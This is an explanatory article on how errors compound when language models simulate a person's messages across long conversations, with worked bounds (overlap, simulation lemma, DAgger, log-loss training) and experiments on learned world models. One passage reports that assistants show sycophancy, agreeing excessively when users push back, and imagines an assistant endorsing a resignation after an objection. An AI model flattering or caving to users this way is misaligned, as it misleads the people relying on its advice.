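# Compounding error when simulating a person's responses across many interaction turns

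## What does it mean to simulate a person over many turns?

A user simulator is a model that produces the messages, choices or judgements a person would give in an interaction. Most current simulators are large language models, so one language model writes as the human and another answers as the assistant. Producing one plausible human message is a fairly ordinary prediction problem, but producing months of them is harder because, after the first message, the simulator works from a conversation it partly made up.

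Suppose a woman talks to an AI assistant about whether to leave her job. She sends 20 messages a day for 90 days, 1,800 in all, and the assistant answers each one. Someone who has her profile, and perhaps her first few days of chat, wants to know what she would conclude by the end. Career questions like hers are fairly common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations. Career questions made up 26% of those, or nearly 10,000 conversations.

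Simulating the woman for 90 days takes 1,800 turns, where a turn is one message from the person and the assistant's reply. The number of turns a simulation has to run is called its horizon. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) caps its simulated conversations at six turns, and *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses customer-service chats of 3 to 15 turns. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) observes that most simulators span only a few sessions, while the trials with real people that it lists last three to twelve weeks. A 90-day simulation is therefore about as long as the longest of those trials, and much longer than most simulations.

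Developers simulate people over many turns mostly to test assistants before release, because real people are slow, expensive and, in some tests, at risk of harm. A poor simulator can make these tests too easy. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compares GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, with a model trained specifically to write the user's side, and finds that GPT-4o's requests were so simple and direct that the assistant could handle them easily. Developers also use simulated users to train assistants by trial and error, guided by a score. The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) supply part of that score by rating each of the assistant's replies.

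The most ambitious use of simulation is to study the assistant's influence on the person. After 90 days, the assistant has partly shaped the woman's opinion of it, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A simulation might show what she would have thought without that influence. A simulated or real person who judges the assistant without having been influenced by it is a counterfactual evaluator.

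### The loop

Write p for the woman's profile and hₜ for the conversation before turn t. Each turn then has the same steps:

1. The simulator takes p and hₜ, gives a probability to every message she might send, and samples one of them, uₜ.
2. The assistant reads hₜ and uₜ and replies with aₜ.
3. Both messages join the record, so that hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, uₜ, aₜ), and the next turn starts from there.

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the core task as the first step, modeling the probability of the next utterance given the conversation so far and some context about the speaker. That context can be empty (an average user), a handful of traits (a forty-year-old accountant who dislikes conflict), or one individual's own chat logs and documents. The woman needs the last kind, because a simulation of accountants in general would at best show what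 they typically conclude.

The record grows quickly. The prompt template in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes no history for the first message and 2i earlier messages when the model writes message i + 1. For the woman's last message, that is 3,598 earlier messages, half of them written by the simulator if it has run from the start. Anything odd the simulator wrote for her on day 3 is still in the record on day 90, unless the software trims or summarises the history.

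### One wrong message

The real woman might also respond differently at the same point in the conversation on two different days, so the fair comparison is between two sets of probabilities for the next message, hers and the simulator's. One-step error is the gap between them when the simulator is given the real history. A common measure of this gap is total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event.

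Suppose that in the second week the assistant suggests she wait for her annual review before deciding. She would reject that outright perhaps 5% of the time, while the simulator has her reject it 25% of the time, so the one-step error at this point is at least 0.2.

On most days the real woman answers that waiting makes sense but that she dreads the review. The assistant asks why. At the second turn she explains that her manager takes credit for her work. The assistant suggests ways to raise the issue, and at the third turn she agrees to try.

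If the simulator instead draws the rejection, she writes that she has waited long enough and wants out. The assistant then has to answer an objection rather than a worry, and it may give way. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% where they did not. (Those figures describe whole conversations, and people who push back may differ in other ways, so they only hint at what one objection does.) If the assistant does give way and tells her that quitting sounds right, the simulator receives a history at the second turn in which she has announced her wish to go and the assistant has approved. The natural next message is about notice periods. By the third turn she is drafting a resignation letter, and the manager who takes credit never comes up.

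The second and third simulated messages may be good predictions given the history before them. If the real woman had written that first message and got that reply, she might well have gone on to notice periods too. But that history is wrong, so even a faithful continuation of it is wrong about her. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) describes a second effect, in machines that learn by copying an expert. A small mistake can carry the copy into a situation that its training examples never covered, where it makes larger mistakes and moves on to still less familiar situations. Compounding error is the growth of total error as later predictions build on earlier mistakes in these ways.

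A rollout is a simulation in which each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. In teacher forcing, by contrast, the simulator is trained or tested on real histories, so its own earlier errors never enter. A teacher-forced test of the three turns above would replace the simulated rejection with what she really wrote, then ask for turn two again. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used this method on 374 real sales conversations, giving a language model the true record up to 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through and asking for the customer's next message. This isolates one-step error but cannot show what happens when errors feed back. Chen expects rollouts to make the errors worse but did not run any.

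Two simulators can score almost the same on one method and very differently on the other. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated shoppers both ways on data from a large Asian shopping platform. Given real histories, a simulator called Customer-R1 matched the shopper's exact next action 31% of the time, and the team's own simulator, OPTD, did so 32% of the time. When both ran freely through single shopping sessions, Customer-R1's error on how often shoppers put clicked items in the cart was 0.40, while OPTD's was 0.04.

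### Environment and decision-maker

From the assistant's side, the woman is part of the environment. The assistant acts by sending a reply, and the environment responds with her next message. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions, so a user simulator is a world model whose environment includes a person. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna system, which learned a model from experience and planned with it.

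Dialogue researchers adopted the idea directly. Their early simulated users followed hand-written rules, often based on an agenda, which was a stack of things the user still had to say, such as the film, the day and the number of tickets. Later simulated users were learned from data. In *Deep Dyna-Q* (2018), Peng, Li and colleagues trained a film-booking assistant partly on conversations with a learned model of user responses, which they called the world model. In its successor, *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (2018), the world model takes the state of the dialogue and the system's last action, and outputs the user's response, a reward and a signal for whether the conversation ends. *Virtual-Taobao* (2018) described a simulated shopping site learned from historical data. Engineers used it to train a product search engine that then did well on the real site. Researchers using language models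 have since replaced most of this machinery with a prompt and a persona.

From the woman's side, the same simulator imitates a decision-maker. She reads the conversation and chooses what to write, and the simulator is meant to choose as she would. The mathematics is the same in both descriptions, since both concern the probability of her next message given everything before it. Xu and colleagues make the link explicit by treating the environment as a "dual agent" that a machine can learn by imitation, like any other agent.

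Theory from both reinforcement learning with learned models and imitation learning applies here, and both fields have bounds on how fast errors can grow with the horizon. But imitation learning usually measures error as the reward the copy loses compared with the expert. By that measure, a simulated person who makes a wiser decision than the real one loses nothing, even though the simulation is bad.

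### Where the errors come from

Some errors are wrong tendencies, where the simulator has the relevant information and still reacts wrongly. In Chen's sales conversations, customers who never bought anything resisted the sale in 25.1% of the messages examined, while the simulator, reading the same conversations, resisted in 13.5%. Chen concludes that the model lacks a "behavioral mode" rather than information, because its training rewards engaged and helpful conversation. That seems mostly right, though the real customers also knew things about their money and their patience that the transcripts didn't contain.

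If the woman's profile doesn't say whether she has savings, even a simulator that has her tendencies exactly right would have to guess. In half of its runs, she might mention having six months' salary in the bank, and both the assistant and the simulator would treat that as true for the rest of the conversation. Across many runs, the spread of conclusions could still be about right for women who fit the profile, but any single run may simulate a different woman from the one who asked.

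Other errors come from events outside the chat, such as a rival firm calling on day 41 or her sister persuading her over dinner. No profile written on day 1 could include these events, however thorough it was. Such events matter in practice. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, and Mitchell and colleagues list outside experiences and changing goals among the main differences between months of conversation and one long session. Some newer simulators generate a life around the chat. *LifeSim* (2026) models a user's inner state together with an external environment, and Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *E2Sim*, link a person's actions to delayed outcomes in a shared simulated world. These simulators produce more believable lives, but they can't predict whether a rival firm will call this particular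 woman on day 41.

Teacher forcing partly hides the error that outside events cause, because the real history includes what the person said about them. Once she has told the assistant about the call, it is part of the simulator's input for later turns. In a rollout, simulated turns replace hers, so the input has no information about the call.

### What counts as getting her right

Trying to simulate a person's exact words is nearly hopeless. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, point out that even the same user may not respond the same way twice. Someone who disagrees may write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. They aim instead to match the kind of reaction, which they break down into belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. This target is more sensible but still difficult. When a language model compared the key points of simulated and real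 responses, their simulator averaged 13.2% across six kinds of text, ahead of every alternative they tried. It scored 6.1% on conversations with AI assistants, where they had no user profiles.

In the woman's case, the natural target is the final conclusion, whether she stays or leaves. A simulator can get her reactions roughly right and still get that conclusion wrong. Chen and colleagues, the TRACER team, first trained their simulator only to imitate real customer-service dialogues. When people saw its conversations beside real ones, they picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet only 12.2% of its sessions ended with the customer handing over contact details, against 51.24% for real customers. A version with further training by reinforcement learning, but without the multi-turn part, reached 52.8%. This suggests that much of the gap came from how the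 first version made decisions rather than from mistakes compounding over many turns.

The last possible target is the distribution of conclusions, meaning how often she would leave if the same 90 days could start over many times. Nobody can observe this for one woman, because she lives through the 90 days only once. Chen and colleagues approximated it by sorting 3,866 real sessions into 762 groups of similar customers with the same merchant and comparing rates within each group. Their finished simulator converted 50.5% of sessions overall, less than one percentage point from the real rate. Within the groups it missed the real rate by 16.5 points on average, and it got the outcome of individual sessions wrong about one time in five. That simulator could be good enough for a company that wants to know how many customers will sign up, but it is much less informative about one particular customer.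 The conversations also had at most 15 turns.

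## How far can a small error per turn carry a simulation from the real person?

A simulator that is nearly right at every turn can still, after enough turns, produce conversations the real person would almost never have. Several theorems bound how fast this can happen. They differ mainly in what they assume about the simulator's errors, and the simplest needs only repeated multiplication.

### The overlap bound

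Let d be the largest one-step error, in total variation distance, that the simulator makes after any possible history. The overlap of two distributions is the share of probability they have in common, which equals one minus their total variation distance. So at every turn, the simulator's distribution over the woman's next message overlaps with her own by at least 1 − d. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out what this implies over many turns.

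Write Pₜ(h) for the probability that the real conversation has reached history h after t turns, and Qₜ(h) for the same probability in the simulation. The overlap after t turns is the sum, over all histories, of the smaller of the two numbers. One more turn changes it as follows:

1. At history h, the real and simulated conversations share a probability of min(Pₜ(h), Qₜ(h)).
2. From h, the woman and the simulator agree on at least 1 − d of the probability of the next message. The assistant is the same program in both conversations, so its reply adds no error.
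3. At least 1 − d of the shared probability therefore stays shared. Errors at different turns sometimes cancel, but that can only raise the overlap.
4. Summed over all histories, the new overlap is at least (1 − d) times the old one.

Both conversations start from the same place, with an overlap of 1, so after t turns the overlap is at least (1 − d)ᵗ. For the woman's conversation, the guaranteed overlap is:

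| Largest error per turn (d) | 10 turns (half a day) | 100 turns (5 days) | 1,800 turns (90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.006% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If d is 1%, the guarantee falls below one half after 69 turns, during the fourth day. By day 90 it is about 1 in 70 million. To keep the guarantee at 90% or higher for all 90 days, d can be at most about 0.006%, or roughly one stray message in 17,000.

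Current simulators seem very far from that. The gap in resistance between Chen's simulated customers and the real ones who never bought implies an average one-step error of at least 11.6%, so the largest one-step error must be at least that high. For that simulator, the guarantee would be at most 29% after ten turns.

### A minimum, not a forecast

The bound is the lowest possible overlap, and the real overlap can be much higher. Suppose the real woman would never resign during the 90 days, but the simulator gives her a 1% chance of resigning at each turn, and once she resigns she never goes back. After 100 turns, she has resigned in 63% of the simulations, so the overlap is 37%, the lowest the bound allows. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example of this kind to prove that their results can't be improved without further assumptions.

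Now suppose the woman has a 50% chance of voicing a worry at every turn, whatever came before. In the simulation, she voices one 51% of the time. The one-step error is again 1%, but the overlap is still 92% after 100 turns and about 67% after 1,800. Over 1,800 turns, the simulator produces an average of 918 worries, compared with her 900. Her own total typically varies by about 21 in either direction by chance, so most simulated transcripts could easily have been hers.

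So the per-turn error d alone doesn't determine how far a simulation strays. Over many turns, a simulator that very occasionally does something the person would never do is worse than one that slightly misjudges how often she does ordinary things.

The overlap also concerns whole transcripts, while people usually care about a coarser conclusion, such as whether the woman leaves her job. If she would leave in 60% of repeats of the 90 days, and the simulator has her leave in 60% of its runs, the conclusions overlap completely even if no simulated transcript resembles a real one. The overlap of conclusions is never smaller than the overlap of transcripts, so a transcript overlap of 90% would put the simulated chance of leaving within ten percentage points of the true one. An overlap of 37% guarantees only that the two are within 63 points, which is of little use. Whether different transcripts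 tend to lead to the same conclusion depends on how stable the person and the conversation are, which the bound doesn't account for.

### The simulation lemma

Researchers who plan with learned models often want a total score rather than a transcript. Suppose the woman would give each of the assistant's replies a score from 0 to 1 for how much it helped. The value of the assistant is the expected sum of these scores over the horizon, H. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the simulation lemma, which limits how far the value in an approximate model can be from the value in the real environment. If the simulator gets the scores themselves right, and only the woman's messages wrong, the version for a fixed number of turns is

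|V − V̂| ≤ d · H(H − 1)/2,

where V is the real value and V̂ the simulated one. With d at 1%, the error is at most 0.45 points out of 10 after ten turns, and 49.5 out of 100 after a hundred. After 1,800 turns the limit is 16,191 points, although the total can't exceed 1,800.

The lemma goes wrong because its usual proof counts some errors more than once. At each turn, the proof counts a fraction d of all probability as newly diverging and losing every remaining point. But some of that probability diverged earlier, and its remaining points were already counted as lost. When d is 1%, only 1% of the remaining 99% can newly diverge at the second turn. By turn 101, the proof has counted more than 100% of the probability as diverged.

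Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap itself. Only the part of the simulation that still overlaps with reality can newly diverge, and the limit becomes

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − (1 − d)ᴴ)/d.

With d at 1%, this gives 0.44 points after ten turns, 36.6 after 100 and 1,700 after 1,800. The last number is at least possible. In the worst case, the simulation's guarantee holds for about 1/d turns, here 100, and the simulation is useless after that.

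The main theorem covers interactions without a fixed end, in which each turn's score counts γ times as much as the one before. A model error of d per turn has the same effect as discounting later turns more heavily, by γ(1 − d) instead of γ. For γ = 0.99 and d = 1%, the highest possible total score is 100. The original lemma allows an error of up to 99 in that total, while the tight version allows about 50.

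### When one slip spoils the rest

So far, d has been the largest error after any history, including histories no real person has produced. A developer usually knows only the average error on real histories. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied what follows from knowing only that average when a machine learns to copy an expert.

Suppose the copy makes a mistake on a fraction ε of turns when it sees the expert's own histories. If it slips at the first turn, it may reach a situation its training never covered, and in the worst case it gets all H turns wrong. A first slip at the second turn can spoil H − 1 turns, and so on. The sum is roughly ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or about εH²/2 mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem for a penalty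 between 0 and 1 on each turn, and limits the copy's total penalty to at most H²ε more than the expert's. If ε is 1%, this limit reaches 100 over 100 turns, equivalent to one mistake per turn.

Ross and colleagues cite a simple 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes at first grows with the square of the horizon. His formula matches a predictor that copies its own last answer in a two-valued sequence, so a mistake persists until another mistake cancels it. For the woman, the two values might be leaning towards staying and leaning towards leaving, and the simulator might infer her current leaning from the last message and get it wrong 1% of the time. It would be wrong on 1 turn in 100 in a teacher-forced test, but in a rollout it would be wrong on about 29 of the first 100 turns and 876 of the first 1,800, by which point it would do no better than chance.

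Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a copy on the expert's behaviour. It then lets the copy act, records the situations the copy gets into, and has the expert say what to do in each. It adds these answers to the training data, trains a new copy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The training data then includes examples of how to recover from the copy's own mistakes, which the expert's original behaviour could not supply.

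With enough data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, DAgger finds a copy whose extra cost is at most uHε plus a constant. ε is the error of the best available copy on all the situations collected, so it may be larger than the ε of ordinary training. u is the most a single wrong action can add to the expert's later costs. If the expert can recover from any slip within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with H. If a slip is irreversible, as a letter of resignation might be, u can be as large as H, and the bound again grows with the square of H.

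When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so a simulator with ε at 1% would make about 18 mistakes in 1,800 turns. DAgger counts a mistake only when the simulator departs from what the woman would write *given the simulated history*. If the simulator wrongly has her quit on day 3 and then responds exactly as she would after quitting, it has made one mistake, but the remaining 87 days are wrong. Eighteen expected mistakes are also consistent with an overlap of about one part in 70 million, because that is roughly the chance of completing 1,800 turns without a mistake.

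### Fitting whole conversations

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that whether error grows with the square of the number of turns depends on the training objective. For some years, this growth had seemed unavoidable when learning from recorded behaviour alone. Older analyses counted mistakes, whereas language models train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. Log losses add up over turns because probabilities multiply, so their sum over a conversation is the log loss of the entire transcript, and minimising it fits the distribution of whole transcripts.

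Their guarantee uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. Its square runs from 0 to 2, and the distance itself is never smaller than the total variation distance. Suppose the true policy is one of N candidates, and the training data are n independent trajectories, each recorded from start to finish. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n.

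The number of transcripts that is enough to guarantee a given overlap doesn't depend on their length. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 3,400 transcripts are enough to guarantee an overlap of 90%, whether they have ten turns or 1,800.

This is consistent with the overlap bound because a longer transcript contains more evidence about each candidate. A candidate that still fits after 1,800 turns must have a much smaller error per turn than one that fits after ten. The result requires a model that uses the same parameters at every turn, as language models do. With separate parameters for each turn, ln N grows with the horizon, and the dependence on the horizon returns. When parameters are shared, Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert, as DAgger does, can't improve on log-loss training in general.

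In their experiments, imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari game player did no worse relative to their experts as the horizon grew. A simplified test on text generation gave broadly similar but messier results. The experts in the robot and game tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more plausible that another program could represent them.

The guarantee is weaker because people act partly by chance. The error in a single outcome at the end, such as whether the woman leaves, still doesn't depend on the horizon, but it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. If every turn is scored and the scores are summed, the number of transcripts needed to estimate the total to within a fixed number of points can grow with the square of the horizon.

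### Could any model contain her?

The result depends on what Foster and colleagues call realizability, the condition that some candidate reproduces the expert's policy exactly. In the woman's case, some setting of the simulator's parameters would have to give the right probability to every message she might send after any conversation history.

The proof allows for chance in her behaviour, and strictly, events outside the chat are no obstacle either. If her sister persuades her to stay on day 30 and she never mentions it, each possible message on day 60 still has a correct probability given only her profile and the chat, and a model could in principle match it.

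The correct probability is hard to estimate because it depends on the whole record in a complicated way. A hint on day 31 that she is less angry with her manager might matter a great deal on day 60, but a simulator that works from a summary or drops old messages may have lost it by then. A developer who only writes a prompt is even more limited, because they can choose only among the characters that one fixed model will play under different prompts. Chen's too-compliant customers came from a simulator controlled only by its prompt, and perhaps no prompt would have fixed them.

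Even a very large model probably has no parameter setting that reproduces a person exactly, a problem called misspecification. This would matter little if training reliably found the best of the imperfect settings, but ordinary training sometimes produces a much worse one.

### Amplification under misspecification

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the model that training selects with the best model in its class. They measure each model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution and ask how many times larger the selected model's distance is than the best model's when data are plentiful.

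One of their constructions, with numbers for 1,800 turns, works like this. In each conversation a person either accepts or rejects every suggestion the assistant makes. One person in 2,500 always rejects, everybody else always accepts, and the profile reveals who is who. There are only two candidate simulators:

- Simulator A gets all the accepting people right but treats the rejecting person as a coin toss at every turn.
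- Simulator B gets the rejecting person exactly right. For about half of the people, all of them accepting, it has a 20% chance of producing a rejection at the first turn.

A is wrong about one conversation in 2,500, and B about one in ten. But A's log loss on the rejecting person is ln 2 at each of 1,800 turns, which averages 0.50 per conversation over everybody, compared with 0.11 for B. Training to minimize log loss therefore selects B, and more data makes that choice more certain.

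Rohatgi and colleagues prove that with log-loss training, the factor multiplying the best model's error can grow in proportion to the number of turns, H, even with unlimited data. This holds when the models never understate the probability of a real action too badly. Without that limit, training can select a bad model even when the best one is almost perfect. The paper also proves that no method that fits the model one position at a time can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than H. However, this proof requires the model to have separate parameters for each position, and it relies on an example in which the best model's error is 2 to the power −H. At 1,800 turns, that error would be too small to measure even after being multiplied by 1,800. The result therefore limits what such methods can guarantee, but it is weak evidence about any particular simulator.

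The data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. A method called the ρ-estimator keeps the amplification factor constant by comparing candidate models in pairs on whole transcripts, using a score that no single transcript can dominate. But it has to search over pairs of models, which is impractical for any large class.

This left open how well a fast method could do. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) settled the question for one simple family, binary autoregressive linear models. Such a model generates a sequence of zeros and ones, computing the probability of each from a weighted sum of known features of the sequence so far. The weights are bounded and stay the same at every position. The learner must be "proper", meaning that it returns a model from this family.

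For this family they give a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor is at most a constant times the smaller of √H and the number of weights. It reduces the influence of exceptional transcripts during training, so that a conversation like the rejecting person's can't outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. They also prove that no polynomial-time proper learner can do better than order √H for models of every size, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, which almost nobody expects.

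For 1,800 steps, √H is about 42. Suppose the best available model has a Hellinger distance of 0.01 from the truth. Leaving out constants, multiplying the squared distance by 1,800 would raise the distance to 0.42, while multiplying it by 42 would raise the distance to only 0.065. But a language model writes tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole messages, so at 50 tokens per message, H would be 90,000 and √H would be 300. Neither theorem covers transformers, the networks behind current language models.

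The bad choice between A and B happens during training, on real histories, before the simulator is given any of its own output. Jiang and colleagues stress that this differs from the usual account of compounding error. A developer could fix every problem caused by unfamiliar simulated histories and still have the wrong model.

### Does the amplification depend on the ruler?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H is partly an artefact of measuring error with the Hellinger distance. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a model's average extra log loss compared with the true distribution. The KL divergence of a whole transcript is the sum of the divergences at each turn, averaged over real histories. By this measure, log-loss training comes within a constant factor of the best model in the class at any horizon H, provided the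 model never gives real behaviour too little probability. The amount of data required still grows linearly with H.

This sum is useful because a teacher-forced test could measure it. In the example of the 50% and 51% worries, the KL divergence is 0.0002 per turn, or 0.36 over 1,800 turns. By a standard inequality, the overlap must then be at least 58%, which is not far below the true 67%. The earlier overlap bound guaranteed almost no overlap in the same case.

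However, Jiang and colleagues have a good reply. In their example, which is much like the one with the rejecting person, the best model's squared Hellinger distance shrinks as 1/H, but the smallest KL divergence in the class stays constant. Log-loss training gets close to that smallest KL divergence, which is itself poor. The Hellinger result seems more relevant to anyone who wants to know the chance that the woman leaves, because a small Hellinger distance limits the error in the probability of any event.

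The log loss on the woman's real messages is her own unpredictability, which nobody knows, plus the simulator's KL divergence. In practice, a difference of 0.0002 per message would be too small to detect against that unknown amount.

### Assumptions that fail for people

The log-loss guarantee needs thousands of independent trajectories from the same expert, but the woman lives through her 90 days only once. With one transcript and a million candidates, the formula gives an upper limit of about 34 on a quantity that can't exceed 2, so the limit is uninformative. A developer can use transcripts from 3,400 other people instead, but then the guarantee covers the population they came from, not her in particular. If half of the women with her profile leave and half stay, a perfect simulator of that population gives her a 50% chance of leaving.

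DAgger needs an expert who can give the right response in any situation the copy reaches. Someone training a self-driving car can look at it halfway off the road and say which way to steer. But the woman being simulated can only predict what she would write after a month in which she had quit, because she hasn't lived that month.

The overlap bound and the simulation lemma require a small error after every history, including rare ones. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Nan Jiang, 2018) shows that if a simulator is wrong about just one action in one situation, and nobody knows which, it can in the worst case be useless for learning how to act in the real environment. The paper also gives conditions that rule such cases out. For the woman, the simulator might be wrong only on the evening when the assistant first tells her to quit, which a test on ordinary conversations could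 easily miss.

The log-loss results also assume that the simulator will run in the environment that produced its training data. For a user simulator, that environment includes the assistant. An unreleased assistant can lead conversations into histories that were rare or absent in the training data, so even a simulator that exactly matched the distribution of transcripts with an earlier assistant would have no guarantee of accuracy with the new one.

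## When do errors grow, level off or settle in the wrong place?

The overlap bound treats any departure from the real conversation as complete and permanent. In practice, departures vary in size and some fade. If the simulator makes the woman sound slightly too angry on day 3, the difference may be gone by day 4, or it may start a simulated quarrel with her manager that changes the rest of the simulation.

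### Growth and damping

Suppose her leaning has a value from 0 (certain to stay) to 10 (certain to leave), and let e(t) be the gap between her real and simulated leaning after t turns. A simple model of how the gap changes is

e(t+1) = g · e(t) + b.

Here b is the fresh error the simulator adds at each turn, and g is the factor by which the existing gap carries over to the next one. If g is below 1, old errors fade. If g is above 1, they grow even when the simulator makes no new ones. Starting from no gap, the gap after t turns is b(1 + g + g² + … + gᵗ⁻¹), because the latest error counts in full, the one before it counts g times as much, and so on. With b at 0.01 points, the gap is:

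| Carry-over per turn (g) | 100 turns (5 days) | 500 turns (25 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1.01 | 1.7 | about 144 |

A gap of 144 is impossible on a 10-point scale. With g at 1.01, the gap would reach 10 points on day 13. The equation would then stop applying, because it only describes errors that still have room to grow.

When g is below 1, the gap levels off at b/(1 − g). This limit is 0.1 points for g = 0.9 and 1 point for g = 0.99. A small change in g can therefore matter as much as a tenfold change in b. A teacher-forced test measures only b, so it would give all three simulators in the table the same score.

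Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of the same form for learned models of an environment. They measure error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the woman's real leaning is exactly 8 and the simulated one exactly 8.01, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the simulated leaning were 0. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Their bound is

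error after n steps ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where Δ is the largest one-step error from any state. K is a Lipschitz constant, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two starting points. The learned model and the real environment each have such a constant, and K is the smaller of the two.

The proof splits each step into two changes. Running the model from the real state instead of the simulated one changes the result by at most the model's constant times the existing gap. Replacing the model with the real environment then adds at most Δ. Making the two changes in the opposite order gives the same bound with the environment's constant, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two constants.

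For linear models without randomness, this bound is the best possible. For other models it can be far too pessimistic, because K describes the worst stretching anywhere. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) tested learned models of networks with 50 connected parts, in seven shapes. They estimated amplification factors from 8.7 to about 225, which would imply that errors explode within a few steps. Yet the median error barely grew between steps 4 and 32 on any shape, and the shape with the highest factor had the lowest error. On three of the seven shapes, however, at least one run diverged.

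### Experiments with learned models

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much compounding error depends on the system being predicted. They built simple linear systems and varied their eigenvalues, which play the role of g. A disturbance dies out when the eigenvalues are below 1 and grows when they are above 1. The researchers trained a neural network on 100 recorded runs to predict one step ahead, then had it predict new runs from its own output.

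In stable systems, the error fell over the first few steps and then levelled off. As the eigenvalues approached 1, predictions quickly got worse, and above 1 they diverged too fast to plot. Systems with eigenvalues below 0.25 all gave similar errors. This fits the equation, since 1/(1 − g) rises only from 1 to 1.33 in that range.

The systems also received random pushes whose effects the network could not learn. Without them, the error was about 100 times smaller, but its curve over time had much the same shape. In the equation, the pushes changed b but not g. Events outside the chat may work similarly in the woman's case. A call from a rival firm adds error, but it doesn't determine whether errors in general fade.

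Lambert and colleagues also compared several types of model on three simulated machines: a cart balancing a pole (cartpole), a robot arm (reacher) and a four-rotor drone (quadrotor). Each type's performance varied a lot from one machine to another. They concluded that long-term error depended most on the system's dynamics, more than on the choice of model.

Newer tests suggest that the choice of model can also matter a lot. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of world model on environments including simulated physics with no randomness or hidden information. One model, MoSim, had low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially with the horizon. The error of the other three changed less on the same systems. Li and colleagues note that MoSim computes each state only from the one before, and suggest that the others gradually lose the details of the starting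 point and rely on general patterns of motion. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell at long horizons, probably because the object came to rest.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. On a long-horizon task, the version with the largest one-step error planned best by a wide margin. The other two did worse than random actions, and the one with the smallest one-step error did worst. The comparison covers only one task and three versions, and planning isn't quite the same as predicting.

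A user simulator also has to imitate a decision-maker, and a stable system offers less protection against compounding errors in that task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copy's errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances die out both in the system alone and when the expert steers it. The copy's own reactions can make the system unstable. In one of their simulations, taking random actions and taking no action both ended with smaller errors than every learned copy.

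The exponential result doesn't contradict the bound from Asadi and colleagues. That bound assumes a small error at every state, but the copy is only known to be accurate at states the expert has visited. The exponential result also requires continuous actions, such as steering angles, and fairly simple kinds of copy. For discrete choices such as words, error grows at most polynomially.

### Settling on the default

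Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe three regimes for simulations in which language models play members of a society. They offer these as concepts for future testing and report no measurements. Each regime describes what happens when researchers run the same simulation twice and change something small in one run, such as adding a few false memories:

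- In linear propagation, the final difference is proportional to the change, so twice as many false memories make twice the difference.
- In divergent amplification, the difference grows faster than in proportion to the change, or grows exponentially over time. Either can happen without the other. With g at 1.01, for example, the gap grows exponentially, but doubling the initial error still only doubles its effect.
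- In convergent contraction, the simulated people all move towards the model's default, meaning the conventional responses it tends to give whatever persona it has.

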